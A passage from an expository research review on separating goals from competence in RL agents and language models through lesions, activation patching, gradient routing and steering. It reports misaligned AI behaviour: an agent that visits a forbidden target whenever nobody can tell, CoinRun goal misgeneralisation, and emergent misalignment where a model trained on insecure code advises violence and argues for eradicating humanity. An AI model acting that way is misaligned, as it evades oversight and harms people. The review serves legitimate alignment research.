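None of this shows whether the damaged agent still tries to push boxes onto the marked squares. It will fail to solve a level if it has lost either its ability to plan or its goal. Morris separated these possibilities in rats by raising the hidden platform above the water. The equivalent in Sokoban would be a level in which each box is one push from a marked square. A damaged agent that solved such levels but failed harder ones would probably have kept its goal and lost its ability to plan.

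However, the network's preferences may not be separate from its planning machinery. Taufeeque and colleagues note that activity in the path channels also resembles an estimate of how good each move is, since routes that lead to marked squares gain activity and blocked ones lose it. During training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so it learned to prefer short routes. Yet the path channels do not represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of its plan meet first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent's preference for short routes therefore depends on how it plans, and a lesion that slowed the growth of plans might change its preferences as well as its skill.

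### Moving the agent and moving the goal

The game-playing agents learned their goals in training, but a language model can be given a goal in its instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a map made of text characters, with one letter for its position and another for the goal, and asked it to choose one move at a time.

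Changing the goal's position and the agent's starting position separately can reveal different failures. In scripted examples from Langosco and colleagues, moving the goal revealed an agent that still went to the old location, and moving the starting point revealed one that had only memorized a route.

Arghal and colleagues made pairs of seven-by-seven maps that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs with different best moves where the model chose a best move on both maps, so that its failures to solve maps could not affect the results. They then ran the model on one map while replacing part of its activity with the activity recorded on the other. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even when they targeted the part of the text that described the map. Replacing it in all layers at once did change the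 move. The move never changed in 144 control runs where both maps had the same best move.

Arghal and colleagues infer that the information determining the model's move is spread across many layers, but they tried only three layers individually, and after each replacement the other layers may still have supplied the original positions. Replacing the activity for the whole map in every layer is very similar to showing the model the other map, so it reveals little about where the information is. They do not report separate results for moving the agent and moving the goal. If one part of the network held only the goal's location, replacing its activity should change the move when the goal had moved but not when the agent had.

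Even separate results would be about locations, because the instruction to reach the goal was the same on both maps. The model's behaviour depends on its instruction, much as the behaviour of the processor that plays Donkey Kong depends on the program stored in its memory. A researcher could keep the map the same and change the instruction, for example to avoid the goal.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to separate mistaken beliefs from a lack of goal-directedness. They trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's activity. It identified the contents of about 70% of squares correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were usually close to the true ones. On average across map sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often pursued the goal competently but was mistaken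 about the map.

That figure probably overstates how many mistakes come from false beliefs. With only four possible moves, some wrong ones will match the reconstructed map by chance. The probe also makes errors. On seven-by-seven maps, 97% of the model's moves were correct on the true map, but only 90% were correct on the reconstructed map, which is supposed to represent the model's beliefs.

In another test, Arghal and colleagues put a key on maps with no door to unlock. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When one of two equally short routes passed a key, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. Langosco and colleagues saw similar behavior in an agent that earned reward only for opening chests. It had trained in mazes with more chests than keys, and when keys were plentiful, it often collected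 them all before opening the last chest.

The researchers suspect that the language model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. This association would be a convenient target for a small goal lesion. If disabling part of the model stopped it from chasing useless keys but left it able to fetch a key to open a door, the lesion would have removed an unwanted pursuit without removing the skill of fetching keys.

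### Choosing actions and estimating value

Many reinforcement learning agents are built with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. In the CoinRun agent, the critic assigned its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall, but the actor went straight through the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor and the critic had learned different goals from the same reward, and neither had learned the intended one.

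This disagreement shows that two parts of an agent can favour different goals, but it isn't a double dissociation, because nobody damaged either part. The actor and critic also share the layers that process the image, so damage there could affect both, and only their final layers are separate. Disabling the critic's final layers after training would not affect the agent's behaviour, because the actor doesn't use the critic's output to choose a move. Disabling the actor's final layers would leave the critic's estimates for any given image unchanged. This would be a perfect double dissociation, but it would only reflect a division that the designers built in. It also wouldn't separate goal from competence, because the actor determines both where the agent goes and how it gets past obstacles.

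The critic and actor have a proposed parallel in research on rats. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) summarizes an account by Holton and Berridge in which "liking" acts as a critic that judges how good something is and "wanting" acts as the actor. The CoinRun agent resembles an animal with "wanting" but little "liking", since it passes the place to which its critic assigns the highest value and goes on to one with a lower value.

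But the roles don't match very well. According to Campero, "liking" is often tied to immediate sensations, whereas "wanting" comes to reflect long-term consequences. The critic in CoinRun estimates long-term reward, so it is quite unlike a rat's reaction to sugar on its tongue. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan's account fits somewhat better. He treats "liking" as a quick first estimate of something's long-term worth, which can help an animal learn before it knows the full consequences.

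### Building in the separation

If a lesion test finds no separate circuits in an ordinary agent, the agent may have none, or the test may be unable to find them. Researchers could tell which is true by running the test on an agent they had trained to have separate circuits.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe a way to train one. Normally, a network uses each training example to adjust weights throughout the network. Gradient routing restricts the adjustments from certain examples to a chosen part. For a layer with activity $a$, it can replace $a$ with

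$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the learning signal. The network's output is the same whatever the value of the mask $m$. If $m$ is 1, learning proceeds normally, and if it is 0, no learning signal passes back through that activity.

Cloud and colleagues used this method on an agent in a five-by-five grid with two destinations, a diamond and a ghost. The network's first layer contained two modules, one for each destination. In some training runs, the researchers could see which destination the agent had reached, so they sent the learning signal through the module for that destination. In the others, they trained the network normally. After training, they disabled the ghost module to steer the agent towards the diamond.

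This worked fairly well even when the researchers could see the destination in only 4% of training runs. They tested the agent on 100 especially difficult grids, in which the ghost was closer than the diamond and the agent received a signal that nobody could see which one it reached. It reached the diamond 70% of the time. When the researchers tried to train another agent not to visit the ghost using rewards alone, it learned to go there whenever the ghost was closer and nobody could tell.

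The 70% figure doesn't show why the other runs failed. The agent might have gone to the ghost, which would mean that the lesion had not fully changed its goal, or it might have wandered until time ran out, which could mean that the lesion had damaged its skill. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the agent still behaves coherently after the lesion, which won't always be true.

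The two modules separate the agent's goals from each other, but they don't separate goals from competence. But the agent uses the same later layers to reach both destinations, so those layers probably contain much of its general ability to move around. An experimenter could disable either the ghost module or some units in the later layers, and record where the agent went and how many unnecessary moves it made. The first lesion should mainly affect the agent's destination, and the second its efficiency. If the test could not detect this difference, its failure to find separate circuits in an ordinary agent would be weak evidence that none exist.

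The experimenter would also need a similar agent that was trained without gradient routing. Cloud and colleagues made this comparison in a small language model trained on children's stories. They routed learning from parts of stories about forests and trees to a set of extra neurons. Deleting those neurons made the model much worse at predicting such stories, while deleting the corresponding neurons from a model trained without routing had little effect.

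Cloud and colleagues found that a module trained with gradient routing tends to absorb related material that they had not routed to it. In one model, they routed only the word "California" to a single unit, but the unit also came to represent other states and cities. The ghost module could likewise acquire some of the skills the agent uses to reach the ghost, so disabling the module might remove those skills along with the goal.

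The table lists which half of a double dissociation between goal and competence each study supplies.

| Study | Half shown | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues, maze agent | Part of the goal half: edits changed the agent's destination, and it could still find its way through mazes | Navigation skill after the edits; whether the channels hold a goal or a location |
| *Searching for Goals*, Craftax agent | Part of the goal half: a small share of the weights transferred a new objective | Skill separately from reward; performance on the original objectives |
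| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban agent | Part of the competence half: erasing plans greatly reduced the number of levels solved | Whether the damaged agent still tried to move boxes onto the marked squares |
| Arghal and colleagues, language model on a grid | Neither: replacing activity changed the model's move only when it covered all layers | Separate effects of moving the agent and moving the goal; a lesion to skill |
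| Langosco and colleagues, actor and critic in CoinRun | Neither: the two parts disagreed about value, without any damage | The effect of disabling either part |
| Cloud and colleagues, agent with gradient routing | Part of the goal half, built in by training: disabling one module changed the destination | Skill after the lesion; the reason for the failed runs |

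## Interventions on valuation and conduct in language models

A language model answering a question does not reveal its goal by choosing a path, as an agent in a maze can. Researchers have instead intervened on things that might be part of a goal or a sign of one, such as the model's prediction of its own success or its tendency to refuse certain requests.

### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that represent how much reward a model can expect. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a probe to read the model's activity at one layer and output a forecast $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text up to token $t$. Training reduced the square of the error

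$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} r(s_T) - V(s_T) & \text{at the last token} \\ \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) & \text{before that} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is just below 1. If one more token raises the forecast from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, the error is about +0.4.

The researchers then discarded the probe's least important inputs. Even with fewer than 1% of its inputs left, the probe could predict, before the model began its answer, whether the answer would be right. They called the remaining inputs, which are positions in the residual stream, value neurons. These neurons seem to exist before any training with rewards. The researchers compared the top 1% in a base model with the top 1% in a copy later trained by reinforcement learning. Of the neurons in at least one set, 28% were in both, against 0.5% expected by chance.

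Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and, for comparison, a random 1%. The model normally solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

If these neurons carry the model's valuation, and valuation is cleanly separate from competence, damaging them should have left the model able to do mathematics. Its poor score therefore seems to count against a clean separation. The result isn't decisive, because a model that had stopped trying would also score badly, just as rats without dopamine starve beside their food. Reading the damaged model's answers would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that had lost only its motivation might abandon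 problems but should make few mistakes in the steps it did write.

The neurons may also do something other than valuation. Random neurons are a weak control here, as in the dispute over the "language network", because they include few outliers. In a later version of the study, Xu and colleagues therefore disabled four kinds of unusually influential component in layer 2. Disabling "rogue dimensions", a few positions that dominate comparisons between the model's internal states, did the most damage. It lowered the score on the same problems by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons, and none of the other three lowered it by more than 2 points. Outliers therefore don't seem to explain most of the damage, although Xu and colleagues still list large activations as a possible confound. Zero ablation may also have exaggerated the effect.

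A more serious possibility is that value neurons encode what kind of problem the model faces. The model needs this information to solve the problem, and a probe could use it to guess whether the model will succeed. The probe's forecasts fit this reading fairly well. Given one problem that a model solved and one that it failed, the probe ranked the solved one higher 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Ranking by question length alone did so 62% of the time, and for the smallest model it was more accurate than the probe on both sets. Removing such neurons would damage reasoning even if the model had no valuation.

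The damage also differed between abilities, as in the earlier ablation studies. Accuracy fell by 16 points on multiple-choice science questions and by about 40 points on two sets of mathematics problems, while factual recall was largely preserved.

Because the reward was for correct answers, the probe learned to predict the model's competence. A system can predict its own failure without caring about it, so even a perfect forecast would not be a goal. An experimenter could separate value from difficulty by training one copy of a model with rewards for correct answers and another with rewards for wrong ones. When a correct answer is likely, neurons that track value should respond in opposite ways in the two copies, while neurons that track the difficulty of a problem should respond in the same way.

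Xu and colleagues also describe "dopamine neurons", named after the theory that dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, not after Berridge's theory of "wanting". They first looked at problems on which the forecast had been badly wrong. One neuron in a 14-billion-parameter model peaked when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped when it made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. The later version used a second probe to find such neurons. Three models averaged 72.3% on the mathematics problems when that probe was used to select each next step from four candidates, compared with 66.1% when the steps were selected at random.

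This shows that the neurons carry useful information about progress, but the researchers read them without disabling them. They did disable 20% of the value neurons in earlier layers, which shifted the peaks and dips of the neuron just described, while disabling a random 20% barely changed them. Damage that wrecks a model's reasoning would probably disturb many other neurons too. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) had already reported learning from errors of this kind in Llama 3 70B, so such signals are probably not limited to models trained on mathematics. It is still unclear whether a model needs them to pursue anything.

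### Recognizing harm and refusing

Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes accept harmful ones and refuse harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mistakes to test whether refusal involves more than recognizing harm. They compared the model's activity at the last token of the user's request with its activity a few tokens later, just before the reply.

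Zhao and colleagues compared a model's internal activity at the end of a request with its activity just before the reply. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request resembled its activity for other harmful requests, but just before the reply it resembled its activity for other accepted requests. When the model refused a harmless request, its activity first resembled that for other harmless requests and then that for other refused requests. The researchers concluded that the earlier activity mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the later activity whether the model will refuse.

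They extracted a pattern of activity for each, and in Llama 2 the two patterns had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either pattern made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the patterns apart, the researchers followed each request with a question: could it cause harm? The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request | Pattern added | Answer |
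|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | No |

The harmfulness pattern made the model treat the cake as dangerous, so it does more than trigger refusals. The researchers also infer that the refusal pattern does not change the model's judgement of harm, because the answer about the cake stayed the same. The last row makes this doubtful, because if the refusal pattern simply makes words like "No" more probable, it would produce "No" for both requests whether or not the model's judgement changed.

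In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a commenter pointed out that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal pattern seems to work shallowly, by eliciting the words of a refusal, and that it would be interesting to know whether models represent declining to answer at all. A better test would use neutral labels, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, and swap them halfway through. If the refusal pattern doesn't affect the judgement, the model should still label both kinds of request correctly.

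Two other findings support the separation without relying on the word "No". When further training led models to accept harmful requests, their internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. The harmfulness pattern also varied more across risk categories than the refusal pattern did.

A model that accepts a request while its activity marks the request as harmful resembles the four frontal patients, who could name a face but showed no skin response to it. The other half of the clinical double dissociation is the prosopagnosic patient LF, who could not identify faces but whose skin still responded to the right ones. LF's counterpart would be a model that could no longer tell which requests were harmful but still refused the harmful ones. There is no such model here. A model that refuses to explain how to bake a cake does not qualify, because that request is harmless.

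That may be impossible if refusal depends on the harmfulness signal. Adding the harmfulness pattern causes refusals, which suggests that refusal follows from recognizing harm. If so, damage to refusal can spare recognition, but damage to recognition should also disrupt refusal, so one would expect only a single dissociation. Training can also change how closely the two are linked. *HARC* (2026) describes a way to couple the harmfulness and refusal patterns, which made models safer without reducing their general capabilities.

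### An "intent" to add or subtract

Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, uses "intent" for a hypothetical state in which a model has selected which task to perform. This state falls between "knowing" what the prompt asks for and "doing" it. A model with the intent to add has selected addition over subtraction, but needn't want anything. Such a state would still work like a very small goal slot, because it would determine which task the model performs, while other parts of the model carried it out.

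Quirke looked for intent in single attention heads and small groups of heads, and required them to pass four tests.

- Disabling the heads harms one kind of task much more than others.
- A simple classifier can tell from their activity which computation the prompt requests.
- After ablation, restoring their normal activity on the prompt's tokens, and not just on the answer's, repairs most of the damage.
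- Transplanting their activity from a prompt that requests one computation into a matched prompt that requests another makes the model perform the first.

The experiments tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times, with factual recall as a control. Screening found a selective group of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Classifiers reading such groups identified the type of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. In the detailed comparison, eight heads or groups passed the first three tests, but all failed the fourth.

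Disabling one attention head in Qwen selectively damaged arithmetic, and a classifier could identify the requested computation from the head's activity. But restoring that activity on the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage, so the head helps produce the answer rather than choose the task. With only ablation and the classifier, an experimenter could easily have mistaken it for the place where the model selects what to calculate.

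The transplants can mislead too. Suppose that activity from "8 plus 2" makes the answer "10" more probable when the model reads "8 minus 2". The head might have carried an instruction to add, the number 10, or general information about the first prompt. Quirke's same-answer control uses pairs of prompts that request different computations but have the same answer, such as "8 plus 2" and "5 times 2". If transplants between these prompts change the model's output about as much, the original effect may come from information about the answer. A same-computation control transplants activity between two prompts that both request addition.

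Effects that had looked specific also appeared in both controls. A head in Qwen that was important for questions about times seemed to transfer the computation, but transplants between prompts with the same computation had just as large an effect. The result closest to a success came from a Qwen head that was not among those screened. Part of its activity seemed to represent choosing from an ordered set, such as the largest or smallest item, whether the set contained numbers, letters or dates. Inserting that activity raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 0.222, making that answer about 25% more probable. However, the log-probability changed about as much in the same-answer pairs, and in the closest cases the insertion never changed which answer the model ranked first.

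Quirke suggests that many of the eight heads help the model keep reading the prompt correctly. Disabling such a head would impair the model and restoring it would undo the impairment, even though the head stores no choice that could be moved elsewhere. The choice might be in the feed-forward blocks or spread across many heads. The tasks were also quite simple, and a longer one might need a more definite state of intent.

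A search for a goal circuit needs a similar control. Suppose an experimenter ran the grid-world language agent described earlier twice, telling it to reach the exit in one run and to fetch a key in the other, and transplanted activity from the key run into the exit run. If the agent then turned left towards the key, the activity might have carried the goal of fetching it or just the next move, "left". The experimenter could repeat the transplant with activity from a run in which the key was on the right, and see whether the agent still turned left towards the key or copied the move to the right.

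### Traits and emergent misalignment

Persona vectors are patterns of activity that correspond to character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. It then steers the model with an average difference in activity, as in the aphasia experiments, here between responses with the trait and responses without it:

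$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}} \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activity in the residual stream at one layer. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers choose the layer where steering affects the trait most, which may not be the layer where it harms the model's abilities least. To show that a vector affects only conduct, they would need to measure both the trait and a range of abilities at several values of $\alpha$. If ability fell at both positive and negative values, steering would probably have pushed the activity outside its normal range.

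Training can change traits on a larger scale. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones, and a very small change to the weights can be enough to cause this. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated the effect by training GPT-4o only on insecure code, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model gave dangerous advice, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued that humanity should be eradicated. Other researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice, with rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and even with training examples that looked harmless individually.

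This looks like the goal half of a double dissociation, since conduct changes drastically in a model that still writes fluently. But the usual scoring method doesn't show whether the model kept its abilities. Another model grades each answer for alignment and coherence, and incoherent answers don't count. That excludes gibberish, but not coherent answers that are harmful because the model has become worse at medicine or law. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues that found this weakness. Their own definition counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it is a genuine change in behaviour and not a loss of capability.

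The EMERGE benchmark uses 3,202 test items to measure capability, coherence, refusals and eight kinds of misbehaviour. The evaluation covered eight models and 13 training datasets. For twelve of the datasets, it included control models trained on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. These controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the effect depends on the bad answers rather than on further training alone.

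Some of the eight measures still depend on skill. Hallucination is one, because a model that has forgotten a fact may well invent an answer. Another is help with dangerous weapons, where a model that knows less chemistry may look safer. Changes in conduct can also look like a loss of ability. A model trained to give bad medical advice might fail a medical exam because it now tends to choose wrong answers, even though it still knows the right ones. The brief retraining suggested earlier as a test of ability could show whether the model had kept the knowledge.

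Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. An earlier study they cite similarly found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice mostly gave harmful recommendations. A single "evil" setting that varied only in strength would not easily produce such different profiles.

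Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training caused misbehaviour that was broad but uneven across questions. They could use a model's activity on the questions before this training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, which suggests that much of the new conduct follows from tendencies the model already had. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but was better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, so in those runs, at least, they could not separate the narrow skill from the broader change in conduct.

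Some researchers expect this kind of spillover. Andy's *How's it going?*, a summary of research at New York University with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, describes an "everything is entangled" view of language models and cites emergent misalignment as evidence. If that view is right, editing one of a model's aims would often change several others.

The opposite half of the pattern would be a loss of ability with conduct unchanged. The ablations by Xu and colleagues and by Quirke caused large losses of ability, but the reported results cover accuracy and answer probabilities, not conduct. One could ask the damaged models EMERGE's questions to see whether they still refused harmful requests and told the truth about things they still knew. As in CoinRun, the damage would have to be partial. Even if the result were clear, the double dissociation would combine an ablation with a change made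 by training, so it would be open to much the same objection as the comparison of McClelland and Lupyan's past-tense networks.

### Why a trait is not yet a goal

If a system has a goal circuit, that circuit should lead it to take different actions in different circumstances. A trait or a refusal habit may only be a regular way of responding. A model's refusal to help with a poisoning does not show that it has the goal of preventing one. An agent with that goal and access to email might also warn the intended victim. Similarly, a model that argues for eradicating humanity in reply to one question may do nothing to bring it about when it has the means.

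A model might flatter out of habit or to win approval, and a version of outcome devaluation could help to tell which. The background material for a task could mention in passing that the user distrusts people who praise their work. A model that flatters to win approval should then become more critical, whereas one that flatters out of habit should continue. The experimenter would first have to check that the model had understood the remark, for example by asking it to predict how the user would react to a compliment.

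The same set-up would show whether steering had removed a goal or only a habit. If subtracting a flattery vector stopped the compliments, but the model began to win approval in other ways, such as agreeing to impossible deadlines, the intervention would have suppressed the habit of flattery and left the goal of winning approval in place.
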